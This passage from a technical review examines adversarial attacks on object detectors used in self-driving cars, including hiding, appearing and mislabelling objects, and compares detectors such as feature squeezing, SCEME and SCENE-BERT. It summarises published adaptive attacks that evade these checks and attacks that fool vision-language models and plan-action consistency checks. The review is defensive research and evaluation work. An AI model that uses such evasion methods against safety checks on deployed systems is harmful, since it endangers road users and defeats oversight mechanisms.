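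Wang and colleagues used measured rates in their formulas to allow for unequal chances of success. The hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues fooled YOLOv3 in 87% of frames, but its calculated success rate over a whole approach was 45%. The rate for the attack of Eykholt and colleagues dropped from 57% to 7%, mostly because it was weak at 5 to 10 metres. The hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues seemed about three times as effective as their appearing attack when measured by frames, but the appearing attack had the higher success rate over a whole approach, with 88% against 45% on the known model and 64% against 12% on unseen ones.

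All of this supports the argument about memory in principle, but the results from the actual cars fit it less well. The one car without spatial memory resisted all six attacks on it, and both successes were against a car that had it. Something else, perhaps the differences between the cars' recognition models, must account for much of the low success rate. The slow driving may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 8 km/h but less than four at 48 km/h, which gives it far less time to store the sign. Because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, the claim that appearing attacks would do better there is still based only on calculation.

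They also did not test miscategorisation, where the effect of memory depends on how the system handles repeated readings of a sign. An attack that changes a speed limit has to work while the vehicle is far from the sign if the system keeps its first reading, or when the vehicle is close if later readings replace it.

Because the car stores signs it has detected, a defence against hiding only needs to restore the sign for about a second at any point on the approach. A defence against an appearing attack has to work throughout the approach, because a single lapse makes the car store a sign that does not exist.

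## Checking whether each object fits its scene

The simplest check on a single image makes a simplified copy, runs the model on both versions and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ too much. It ignores what the image shows. More ambitious checks use context, meaning which objects, backgrounds and scenes usually occur together. They test, for example, whether a boat belongs in a field of cows, or whether a region that looks like a pedestrian should be labelled "background".

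### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) designed the simpler kind of check for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The check simplifies, or squeezes, the image by reducing the number of colour levels and smoothing each pixel with its neighbours. It flags the image if squeezing changes the model's prediction a lot.

Suppose the check reduces the 256 brightness levels of each colour to eight, spaced about 36 steps apart. A pixel with a value of 100 and its perturbed version at 108 both become 109, which removes the perturbation at that pixel. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8 steps pushes about 22% of pixels over a boundary into the next level. Those pixels end up further from their original values than before, but the remaining perturbation no longer matches the pattern the attacker calculated, so the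 model may return to its correct answer.

The two squeezers suit different perturbations. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, colour reduction works well against attacks with an L2 or L∞ limit, which change many pixels slightly. It works less well against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels a lot, but smoothing works well against those. The best smoother was a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, removing isolated outliers. The review adds that Xu and colleagues did not consider squeezing reliable enough to restore correct predictions on its own, so they concentrated on detecting attacks.

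An object detector returns a list of boxes, so a check that looks for changes in its output needs a different definition of a change from one used for a classifier. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate classifier on cropped objects. Their version of feature squeezing crops a region, squeezes it and compares the classifier's predictions before and after squeezing. The classifier correctly labelled 95.6% of clean crops on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, and 87.1% on COCO, which has 80.

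Yin and colleagues instead ran the object detector itself on the whole image, before and after squeezing, and compared the boxes it found. For each box in the squeezed image, their algorithm finds the most similar overlapping box in the original and measures the distance between the two. The distance is 1, the maximum, if the labels differ or if nothing overlaps. The image's score is the largest of these distances. An image therefore gets the highest possible score if a hidden pedestrian reappears after squeezing, but a clean photograph also gets that score if squeezing changes the label of one small, blurry object.

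Neither version worked well. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and Li and colleagues measured between 0.54 and 0.78 for theirs, depending on the attack and the dataset. Yin and colleagues measured 0.52 to 0.79.

The lower scores in Li and colleagues' test may be partly due to its set-up. They computed the perturbations on Faster R-CNN but ran the squeezing check on a different network. If the perturbation did not fool that network, its predictions would agree before and after squeezing, and the check would detect nothing. They also copied the squeezing settings from Xu and colleagues' code without adjusting them for cropped regions. Yin and colleagues avoided the first problem by running the check on the attacked model, but their version still scored no higher than 0.53 on VOC with Faster R-CNN.

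### SCEME: profiling a region and its surroundings

Li and colleagues' method, SCEME (Structure ContExt ModEl), is the first published context-based check on object detectors. It takes the region proposals inside Faster R-CNN and tests each one against the label the detector gave it.

SCEME treats the image as a graph. Each region proposal is a node connected to every other region's node, and one more node represents the whole scene. Each region's node starts with r, the list of numbers that Faster R-CNN computes for the region and normally uses to classify it.

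The connections can carry four kinds of context. Several region proposals usually cover the same object, such as a car, and should all receive the same label. Different objects, such as cars and traffic lights, tend to occur together at typical relative positions and sizes. Objects also tend to appear with particular backgrounds, such as boats with water, and to fit the scene as a whole.

SCEME learns to give each pair of regions an attention score, based on their location, appearance and size, that sets how strongly one region influences the other. It does this without information about which regions belong to the same car and which are background. For each region, SCEME multiplies the features of all other regions by these scores and adds up the results. The sum is the message that the region receives from its neighbours. The region also receives a message from the scene node.

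A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network originally developed for sequences such as sentences, then combines each message with the region's own features. It uses two sets of numbers between 0 and 1, called gates. The reset gate γr controls how much of r goes into a candidate for the new features, together with the message. The update gate γu controls how much of the old r survives:

new features = γu · r + (1 − γu) · candidate

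If a feature has a value of 0.8 and the candidate is 0.2, an update gate of 0.9 gives 0.74, so the surroundings have little effect, while a gate of 0.3 gives 0.38, so they have a much larger one. SCEME uses one GRU for the scene message and another for the message from the other regions, then averages their results.

Li and colleagues trained this network to find and label objects from the updated features, as the object detector does, while keeping Faster R-CNN fixed. During training they randomly blanked out parts of r, which made the network rely more on the surroundings.

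For attack detection, SCEME does not use the labels that this network produces. It uses the gates, because they record how the region's features interacted with the surroundings. The two GRUs have two gates each, and together with the original features they form the region's context profile:

x = [r, γu1, γu2, γr1, γr2]

The last step is to decide whether a profile is normal for its label. For each class, Li and colleagues trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input into a much shorter code and then rebuilds the input from it. The code is too short to store every detail, so the network relies on regularities in its training data. An auto-encoder trained on the profiles of clean cars therefore rebuilds the profiles of other cars accurately but those of giraffes badly. "Background" has its own auto-encoder, so the method can also look for hidden objects.

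For each new image, SCEME computes the profile of each region proposal and passes it to the auto-encoder for the label that Faster R-CNN assigned. If an attack makes Faster R-CNN label a stop sign as a car, the stop sign's profile goes to the "car" auto-encoder, and if an attack hides a pedestrian, the pedestrian's profile goes to the "background" auto-encoder. SCEME flags the region if the reconstruction error, the difference between the profile and its rebuilt version, exceeds a threshold. SCEME requires only clean images for training.

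### How much the context contributes

Li and colleagues tested all three attacks in digital and "physical" form on both datasets. The digital attacks perturbed only the area inside the box around the object, and the physical ones used smooth stickers in printable colours on the object's surface. To measure the effect of context, they also trained auto-encoders on r alone, without the gates. The table gives the ROC-AUCs.

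| Dataset | Attack | Feature squeezing | SCEME, r only | SCEME, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | digital miscategorisation | 0.724 | 0.866 | 0.938 |
| VOC | digital hiding | 0.620 | 0.976 | 0.981 |
| VOC | digital appearing | 0.597 | 0.828 | 0.869 |
| VOC | physical miscategorisation | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| VOC | physical hiding | 0.661 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| VOC | physical appearing | 0.653 | 0.927 | 0.970 |
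| COCO | digital miscategorisation | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| COCO | digital hiding | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| COCO | digital appearing | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| COCO | physical miscategorisation | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| COCO | physical hiding | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| COCO | physical appearing | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

SCEME scores much higher than feature squeezing in every row, but most of the gain comes from the region's features rather than the gates. For digital miscategorisation on VOC, the score rises from 0.724 with feature squeezing to 0.866 with the region's features alone and 0.938 with the full profile, so the gates account for about a third of the gain. The gates help most against digital miscategorisation and digital appearing attacks, and account for almost none of the gain against digital hiding.

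The features in r include some context because, as Li and colleagues point out, each feature deep in the network draws on a large part of the image. But the results suggest a simpler reason why r works so well. An attack only has to change a region's features until the classifier gives the wrong label. A stop sign altered just enough to be classified as a car still has features unlike those of a typical car, so the auto-encoder reconstructs them badly. An attacker who knew about the auto-encoder could keep changing the features until they looked typical.

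Li and colleagues also found that SCEME did better when more region proposals covered the attacked object. For digital miscategorisation on VOC, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.830 with one to three proposals to 0.950 with nine to twelve. Feature squeezing showed no such trend, which supports the idea that SCEME exploits disagreement between overlapping regions.

SCEME detected digital appearing attacks better when the false object overlapped a real one. On VOC, its ROC-AUC was 0.924 when the IoU between the two objects was 0.4 to 0.5, but 0.748 when there was no overlap. On COCO, it fell from 0.910 to 0.769. A digitally added false car on an empty stretch of road is therefore among the hardest cases for SCEME. The stickers were much easier to detect, with ROC-AUCs of at least 0.939 even without overlap.

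The evidence that SCEME uses relationships between different objects is weaker. On COCO, its score for digital miscategorisation was 0.976 in images with one object, fell to 0.891 with four and recovered to 0.965 with six. Li and colleagues suggest that the score falls at first because each object is smaller and gets fewer region proposals, and then recovers as relationships between objects begin to compensate. That may be right, but SCEME scored at least as well on images with one object, which have no such relationships, as on images with more.

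### The stop-sign test

Li and colleagues also measured recall at fixed false positive rates. They took 1,000 perturbed stop signs from COCO, all of which Faster R-CNN mislabelled.

| False positive rate per region | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| SCEME, r only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| SCEME, full profile | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |

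Feature squeezing did slightly worse than flagging regions at random, which would catch 5% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. The gates are more useful than the ROC-AUCs suggest. They add only two percentage points of recall at a false positive rate of 10%, but they raise recall from 33% to 54% at a rate of 0.1%.

The strict end of the table is the most useful because the false-alarm rates are per region. With 300 independent regions, as calculated earlier, even a 0.1% rate could mean a false alarm on about a quarter of clean images. Li and colleagues give no recall for the far stricter thresholds that would reduce that share to 1%. Their scoring rule also favours SCEME a little, because it counts an attack as caught if SCEME flags any region on the object.

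The wrong labels in this test were also easier to spot than the one that motivated the method. Li and colleagues introduce SCEME with a stop sign that the model misclassifies as a speed limit sign, but COCO has no class for speed limit signs. Their COCO tests covered only wrong labels for which they had trained an auto-encoder: stop sign, background, car, dining table, chair, bowl, giraffe, person, zebra, elephant, cow and cat. At a road junction, a giraffe is much more out of place than a speed limit sign. Stop signs and speed limit signs have similar shapes, sizes and surroundings, so recall for that swap could be well below 54%, and nobody has measured it with SCEME.

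### Pasted stickers and missing classes

For the "physical" attacks in the SCEME tests, Li and colleagues pasted stickers into the image files instead of printing and photographing them, because they needed far more images than they could stage. They argue that this favours the attacker, who fully controls how the sticker looks in the final image. It may also favour SCEME, because a pasted sticker is always sharp and never in shadow, and may stand out more to the auto-encoders than a printed one seen from 20 metres away. SCEME scored higher against the stickers than against the digital perturbations for both miscategorisation and appearing attacks, but only tests with photographs of printed stickers could show whether that advantage holds.

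On COCO, only 11 of the 80 object classes had an auto-encoder. Li and colleagues chose the ten with the most training profiles and added "stop sign" because researchers attack it so often. They say the other 69 classes had too few examples for an auto-encoder to learn what is normal. Apart from "stop sign", the COCO results therefore describe only the classes for which SCEME had the most data, and a system covering all 80 would probably do worse. VOC is a fairer test because SCEME covered all 20 of its classes.

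The tests also did not include attacks on the first stage of Faster R-CNN, which SCEME depends on. In the digital tests, the perturbation was always inside the object's own box, so attacks from elsewhere in the image remain untested.

SCEME occasionally flags an object that was not attacked. In one photograph, the attack changed the label of a horse, which disturbed the context of the person next to it so much that SCEME flagged the person as well. Li and colleagues say that this rarely happens. The error hardly matters if SCEME is used only to decide whether to distrust an image, but a system that discards flagged objects would miss a real person.

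### SCENE-BERT: describing the scene as a sentence

Because SCEME uses internal data from Faster R-CNN, it cannot run on YOLO, and it needs retraining whenever the Faster R-CNN model changes. A check that uses only the final list of objects would avoid both problems. Li and colleagues tested a basic version that compared the reported labels with counts of how often pairs of classes occur together. It scored 0.675 on VOC and 0.605 on COCO against digital miscategorisation. It could not handle hiding or appearing attacks because the counts had no entry for background.

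Yin and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Li's, replaced the counts with a language model. Their method, SCENE-BERT, turns the list of objects into a sentence in an artificial language. It divides the image into a three-by-three grid and represents each object as one word, made up of the number of the cell that contains the centre of its box and its label. With nine cells, VOC's 20 classes give a vocabulary of 180 words and COCO's 80 classes give 720. The words follow the order of the cells.

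The language model is a small version of RoBERTa, which is trained to predict masked words in a sentence from the remaining words. Yin and colleagues used the datasets' correct labels as training sentences, so SCENE-BERT could be trained without the output of any particular object detector.

To check an image, SCENE-BERT masks the first word and predicts it from the others. It records the model's confidence in the word that the object detector reported, or 0 if that word is not among the predictions. It then restores the word and repeats this for each remaining word in the sentence. The lowest of these confidences is the image's consistency score, and a score below the threshold raises an alarm. Using the lowest makes sense because an attack on one object should make one word implausible, and in an image with many objects that word would have little effect on an average.

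An example street scene has a stop sign at the top right, a car in the centre and a person at the right-hand edge. If the cells are numbered row by row from the top left, the sentence is "3-stop sign, 5-car, 6-person". The confidences in the following table are invented, and the threshold is 0.05.

| Case | Confidence for each word | Image score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3-stop sign 0.20, 5-car 0.35, 6-person 0.30 | 0.20 | no |
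| Stop sign becomes an umbrella | 3-umbrella 0.01, 5-car 0.30, 6-person 0.35 | 0.01 | yes |
| Person hidden | 3-stop sign 0.25, 5-car 0.35 | 0.25 | no |
| False boat appears | 3-stop sign 0.15, 5-car 0.30, 6-person 0.25, 8-boat 0.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| False car appears | 3-stop sign 0.20, 5-car 0.40, 6-person 0.30, 8-car 0.35 | 0.20 | no |

The check can detect the umbrella and the boat because they don't fit the scene, but it misses the false car because a second car is normal in a street. When the attack hides the person, there is no implausible word for the check to find. In this example the score even rises, because a stop sign and a car fit well together.

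Yin and colleagues tested SCENE-BERT on Faster R-CNN and YOLO with up to 10,000 attacked images for each type of attack. The perturbations were digital, covered the whole image and changed each pixel by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps. They compared SCENE-BERT with their own version of feature squeezing and, on VOC, with SCEME. Since SCEME scores regions, they gave each image the highest reconstruction error of any of its regions. These are the ROC-AUCs per image:

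| Dataset and object detector | Check | Miscategorisation | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| VOC, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| VOC, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
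| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| COCO, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| COCO, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

SCENE-BERT does almost equally well on both object detectors, which supports the claim that it works with any model. Against miscategorisation and appearing attacks, it matches or comes close to SCEME, although it uses only labels and rough positions. The positions help, since the ROC-AUC fell for all three attacks when Yin and colleagues ignored the cell numbers and checked only the labels.

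Their summary says that SCENE-BERT is only 5% worse than SCEME. That is true of miscategorisation, but for hiding the gap is 0.21.

### Why hiding is easy for SCEME and hard for SCENE-BERT

SCEME can still inspect a hidden object as long as a region proposal covers it. In Li and colleagues' tests, the first stage of Faster R-CNN failed to propose any region for the hidden object in fewer than 1% of cases. A pedestrian's features differ so much from those of an empty pavement that r alone gives a ROC-AUC of 0.976 against the digital hiding attack on both datasets. Hiding is the easiest attack for SCEME to detect in every test except the one with stickers on COCO, where it scored 0.968 against hiding and 0.989 against both miscategorisation and appearing attacks.

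SCENE-BERT receives only the list of objects, which no longer includes the pedestrian. Yin and colleagues expected the missing word to make some of the remaining ones less plausible, such as a watch that is neither on a person nor on a table. But few objects depend on each other that closely. The average COCO image contains 7.7 objects, so hiding one changes little, and the ROC-AUC of 0.55 is barely better than guessing. VOC images average 2.3 objects, so each object is a larger part of the sentence, and the ROC-AUC is 0.74.

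Even 0.74 may overstate SCENE-BERT's performance. Yin and colleagues left out images with only one object, since SCENE-BERT needs at least two to compare. If an attack hides one of two objects, it leaves a one-word sentence, and the model has to predict that word without context. Its confidence will usually be low, which raises an alarm. The clean images in the test had at least two objects, so they would rarely have produced one-word sentences. In ordinary use, many clean images contain a single object, and they would raise the same alarm. The effect on the result depends on how many of the attacked images had just two objects, which Yin and colleagues do not report.

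An attacker who hides every object does even better. The algorithm then has no words to check, so the score stays at its starting value of 1, which means perfect consistency. The TOG attack, which empties the list, would therefore pass.

Feature squeezing beats SCENE-BERT against hiding in three of the four comparisons, by 0.74 to 0.55 in the clearest case, probably because squeezing sometimes brings the hidden object back, so that the two lists differ. But its scores vary so much between models and datasets that 0.74 on one combination gives little reason to expect the same on another.

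SCEME's advantage comes with lower speed as well as less flexibility. It processes hundreds of region proposals for each image, while SCENE-BERT runs once for each object on the list.

### Wrong labels that fit the scene

SCENE-BERT catches wrong labels only if they are out of place in the scene. Yin and colleagues show two attacks that SCENE-BERT caught and SCEME missed, which made the detector label a bird as a boat and a horse as a dining table. They suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders gave too much weight to the region's appearance and too little to its context.

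Other attacks got past SCENE-BERT. When the attack relabelled a person as a horse, the resulting list was "person, horse", a common combination. SCENE-BERT also missed a keyboard relabelled as a laptop next to another laptop, and a bus relabelled as a car. It raised a false alarm on a clean photograph of a person lying on a cow, with a boat in the same picture, because boats and cows hardly ever occur together in the training images.

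Yin and colleagues argue that wrong labels do less harm when they fit the scene. A self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid it, and they think that mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign may not cause an accident either. This argument holds only when both labels call for the same action, and many pairs of road signs call for different ones. Speed limit signs for 30 and 80 stand on the same kind of pole beside the same kind of road, so checking the context can't reveal an attack that swaps them. The example of the person labelled as a horse also casts doubt on the argument.

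They also expect attacks that respect context to take more effort, because the wrong label must also fit the scene. The extra effort turned out to be modest. *ADC* (2021) built attacks against context checks that typically fooled the object detector in over 85% of cases and evaded the check in over 80%.

### Vision-language models as context checks

SCENE-BERT learned what normal scenes contain from the labels of a single dataset, either VOC or COCO. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, has learned from a vastly larger collection. It could in principle check whether the object detector's list matches the image, for any class and without a separate auto-encoder for each. Its input would also include the pixels of a pedestrian hidden from the detector, which SCENE-BERT does not receive.

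No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test this kind of check against all three attacks on an object detector. There also seem to be no results for SCEME or SCENE-BERT on current object detectors, such as YOLO26 or the transformer-based models. SCENE-BERT needs only a list of boxes and labels, so it would work with these detectors unchanged, but SCEME would need a substitute for the region proposals it uses. Recent studies do include tests on related problems.

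*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a working attack detector. Its system uses a database of known adversarial patches, pasted into ordinary photographs at random positions and sizes. To check a new image, the system divides it into a grid and converts each cell into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the cell's content. It retrieves the most similar database entries and gives them to a vision-language model as examples, along with the new image. The model then outputs whether the image contains an adversarial patch.

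They tested the system on APRICOT, a set of 873 photographs of scenes with real printed patches. Without labelled examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini 2.0 answered correctly for 56% to 63% of the photographs, depending on patch size. With four examples, it reached 94% to 98%. A simple similarity search in the database, without any vision-language model, reached 57% to 70%, slightly better than Gemini without examples.

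Gemini therefore needed examples of adversarial patches to find them, because what it had learned about scenes in general was not enough. This makes the method more a search for familiar patterns than a check of context. Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on a representative database. Every photograph in APRICOT contains a patch, so unless they added clean ones, the figures measure recall but not the false positive rate. The method also outputs only "attacked" or "not attacked", without identifying whether the patch hid an object, changed its label or created a false object, and the paper does not report results separately for these three effects.

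*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a different signal, the similarity between the image and a fixed set of general descriptions. It measures this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The method condenses the similarities into 43 numbers, and a small network trained on clean and attacked images classifies the pattern as suspicious or not. Some of the numbers measure how far the pattern lies from that of clean images, much as SCEME's reconstruction error does. Others measure how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly blurred, shifted or altered in contrast, which is the idea behind feature squeezing.

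In one test, the basic similarity statistics alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.947. Adding the measures of stability raised it to 0.978, more than any other single addition, and using the full set of measures gave 0.987. Scores across all the standard tests were between 0.91 and almost 1. When the attacker took the check into account, average scores fell to 0.79 and 0.84 on two datasets. These tests all used small images with one label each, and the attacks targeted CLIP itself. A street scene in which one of twelve objects has the wrong label is a different problem, because the other eleven still match their descriptions.

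*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) also uses altered copies, but to protect a vision-language model's captions. The method makes ten versions of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and compressing it, and compares their embeddings with that of the original. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold for this comparison so that 95% of clean images pass without further checks. For images that do not pass, the model captions every version, and large differences between the captions indicate an attack. A separate language model then combines the details on which most captions agree. A defender could apply the same procedure to lists of objects, which would amount to feature squeezing with more copies and a majority vote, but Kadvil and colleagues did not test this.

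Other researchers use language to correct mistakes without raising an alarm. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) adds automated commonsense reasoning to a car's vision model. For example, if all the cars ahead slow down and steer around the same spot, the system concludes that something is in the way, even if the vision model has detected nothing there. Such indirect evidence could expose a hidden object, and SCENE-BERT's list of labels does not contain it. The study covers faulty traffic lights and unexpected obstructions, not attacks. It also proposes using the reasoning only when the vision model is uncertain, but a successful attack can leave the model confident in a wrong answer.

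*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a vision-language model to train better sign classifiers. Its physical test used photographs of a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, taken from four distances between 76 centimetres and 4.6 metres, with two printed bars covering about 19% of the sign's surface. Four ordinary classifiers classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the specially trained versions did so in 12. This is one of the few tests on a speed limit sign, but it involves a single sign at close range, and the attacker did not have access to the specially trained classifiers.

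A consistency check can also fail because everything it compares comes from the same corrupted image. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studied robotics models that take in an image, write out a plan and then choose an action, and tested whether a mismatch between plan and action reveals an attack. The check was nearly perfect when the attacker swapped an object's name in the written plan, with a ROC-AUC of 0.996, but scored only 0.55 to 0.69 when the attacker perturbed the image. The perturbation probably misleads the plan and the action in the same way, so the two still agree.

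The same danger applies to a vision-language model that checks an object detector's list, if one perturbation can fool both. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models that aims to conceal a chosen object while keeping the model's description of the rest of the scene coherent. If the attack also hid the object from the detector, the object would be missing from both the list and the description, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

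## How attackers who know the check get past it

All the results for SCEME and SCENE-BERT so far come from attacks that ignored the check. The attacker computed a perturbation that fooled the object detector, without trying to change the check's score.

Suppose 1,000 perturbations within the pixel limit would make the model label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a check flags 990 of them. An attacker who ignores the check finds one of the 1,000 more or less at random, so the check appears to have a recall of 99%. An attacker who knows how the check works searches for one of the other ten. If that search always succeeds, recall is zero, although the check hasn't changed. The attacker has many perturbations to try, because a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values to adjust.

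A check's score on ordinary attacks measures how well it catches typical perturbations, but the check is secure only if attackers can't find one it misses. Without a mathematical proof, researchers have to test this with an adaptive evaluation, in which they attack the check with full knowledge of how it works.

### Ten broken checks for image classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed how much knowing the check helps an attacker. They took ten checks for image classifiers from seven then-recent papers and tested them against three kinds of attacker, using handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10).

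The first attacker did not know about the check but used a stronger attack than many of the original papers had. That was enough to make six of the ten checks much less effective than their designers had believed. One check, which reads the classifier's inner layers, detected 99% of simple attacks. It detected 81% of the stronger attacks, while also flagging 28% of clean images.

The second attacker knew everything about each check and beat all ten. Carlini and Wagner measured a check's protection by how much larger it forced the perturbation to be. Five checks gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two gave more, but only on simple images. The check on the inner layers forced the perturbation to be 34% larger, but people still could not see it.

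The third attacker knew the type of check but did not have the trained version or its exact training data. In one test, Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half and gave one half to the attacker, who trained a copy of the defended classifier and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the defender's version 98% of the time, so keeping the parameters secret gave little protection.

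Two of the failures are directly relevant to the checks for object detectors. One check measured how typical an image's internal features were for its label, much as SCEME's auto-encoders do. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image looked more typical than the original in 80% of cases, even though the attacker had not tried to make it so. Another defence blurred every image before classifying it, which is close to feature squeezing. Blurring undid 80% of the ordinary attacks. But the blur is a fixed calculation applied before the classifier, so an attacker can take it into account, and doing so required no larger a perturbation than before. Feature squeezing is somewhat harder to evade because it compares the predictions before and after squeezing, so the attacker has to fool the model on both versions of the image.

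The most resistant check ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. Their second attack, with a better-chosen objective, succeeded 98% of the time. The first result alone would have made the check look fairly robust.

### Why adaptive tests are hard to standardise

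In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. The designers had tried to test these defences with adaptive attacks but stopped too early. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each one needs tuning to a particular defence.

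This makes a standard test difficult to write. A fixed set of attacks can show that a check is weak, but a check that withstands the set may still fail against an attack designed for it. Carlini and Wagner mostly advise researchers on what to report. They ask for results on more than one dataset, against both the strongest known attacks and an attacker who knows the check, with recall at a false positive rate of 1%. They also ask researchers to release their code, which the designers of seven of the ten checks had not done.

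Recent work follows this advice only in part. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their CLIP-based check against adaptive attacks, and it outscored four older checks tested the same way, which had average ROC-AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. But the paper gives few details of the adaptive attack, so readers can't judge how strong it was. It also reports recall at a fixed false positive rate only for an ordinary attack, where the check caught 93% at a 5% false positive rate. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.79 would mean a recall of about 31% at a 5% false positive rate and 12% at 1%.

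In 2026, Winter and colleagues proposed a common benchmark for object detection because earlier studies used different datasets, measures and perturbation limits. It compares different digital attacks, and different ways of training object detectors to resist them. It does not test attack detectors, so it does not solve the problem of evaluating them against adaptive attackers.

### SCEME against an attacker who knows it

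Shasha Li and Mingjun Yin, who led the work on SCEME and SCENE-BERT respectively, also led *ADC*, which they describe as the first adaptive attack on a context check. SCEME flags a region whose context profile looks abnormal for its label. The adaptive attack therefore searches for an image that produces normal-looking profiles as well as the wrong output an ordinary attack looks for. It could perturb the whole image, changing each pixel value by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps.

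The researchers counted an image as flagged if any of its regions exceeded the threshold, which they set so that 10% of clean images were flagged. They report a fooling rate, the share of attempts that fooled the object detector, and a bypass rate, the share of those successful attempts that SCEME failed to flag. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that fooled the detector and went unflagged.

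| Dataset | Attack | Fooling rate, adaptive | Bypass rate, adaptive | Both, adaptive | Both, ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | miscategorisation | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80% | 19% |
| VOC | hiding | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86% | 30% |
| VOC | appearing | 68.2% | 96.4% | 66% | 39% |
| COCO | miscategorisation | 86.9% | 83.7% | 73% | 11% |
| COCO | hiding | 90.8% | 75.5% | 69% | 11% |
| COCO | appearing | 66.4% | 86.1% | 57% | 15% |

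SCEME stopped most of the ordinary attacks. On VOC, ordinary miscategorisation fooled the object detector in 97% of attempts, but only 20% of those got past the check. When attackers adapted to the check, 89% of attempts fooled the detector and 91% of those got past the check. The threshold favours the defender because it flags one in ten clean images, a false alarm rate few operators would accept. A threshold that raised fewer false alarms would let through every attack in the table that already passes, and probably more.

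Evading the check lowered the fooling rate most for appearing attacks, from 91% to 68% on VOC, and did not lower it at all for hiding attacks. A false label or a false object has to fit in with what is around it, so the attack may have to change other parts of the image too. In one photograph, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and part of the car park behind it as a table. In another, it made the detector label a car as a bicycle and detect a false person on top of it. The table and the person were by-products of the search for normal-looking profiles, not targets the attacker had set.

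Hiding had a high fooling rate because a hidden object only has to pass for background, which can occur next to almost anything. But it also had the lowest bypass rate of the three attacks on both datasets. This is probably because the attack has to disguise the hidden object's own features, the same features that made ordinary hiding attacks so easy to detect.

Adding supporting objects can make an attack easier to detect. A miscategorisation attack that also invents a person leaves two false entries in the list of detected objects instead of one, and data from a second sensor could reveal either of them.

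### Less knowledge, less of the image, more objects

The figures above are for an attacker who has the defender's exact models. *ADC* also tests a grey-box attacker, who trained a separate object detector and separate auto-encoders on different photographs from the same collection. In another test, the attacker had the exact models but could change only the pixels inside the target object's box. The table gives the share of attempts that both fooled the object detector and passed the check.

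| Dataset | Attack | Whole image, exact models | Whole image, own copies | Target box only, exact models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | miscategorisation | 80% | 81% | 59% |
| VOC | hiding | 86% | 74% | 79% |
| VOC | appearing | 66% | 66% | 33% |
| COCO | miscategorisation | 73% | 64% | 59% |
| COCO | hiding | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| COCO | appearing | 57% | 52% | 39% |

Working from copies lowered the attacker's success rate by at most 12 percentage points, and by almost nothing in half of the cases. Nearly all of the drop came from fooling the object detector less often, while the bypass rates hardly changed. However, the attacker still knew a lot about the system, because the copies had the same architecture and classes as the originals. An attacker who had to guess which check a system uses would face a harder problem.

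Restricting the attack to the target box halved the success of appearing attacks on VOC and reduced the success of miscategorisation attacks by about a quarter. It made little difference to hiding attacks, which succeeded slightly more often on COCO. This is good evidence that hiding needs few changes outside the box. The results also show that the attacker's main difficulty was producing the false object or label rather than getting past the check, because bypass rates in the restricted test stayed above 80% while the fooling rate for appearing attacks on VOC fell to 35%.

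On COCO, the share of attempts that both fooled the detector and got past the check tended to fall as the number of objects in the image rose. The researchers suspect that more objects make it harder for an attacker to keep everything in the image consistent with the false label.

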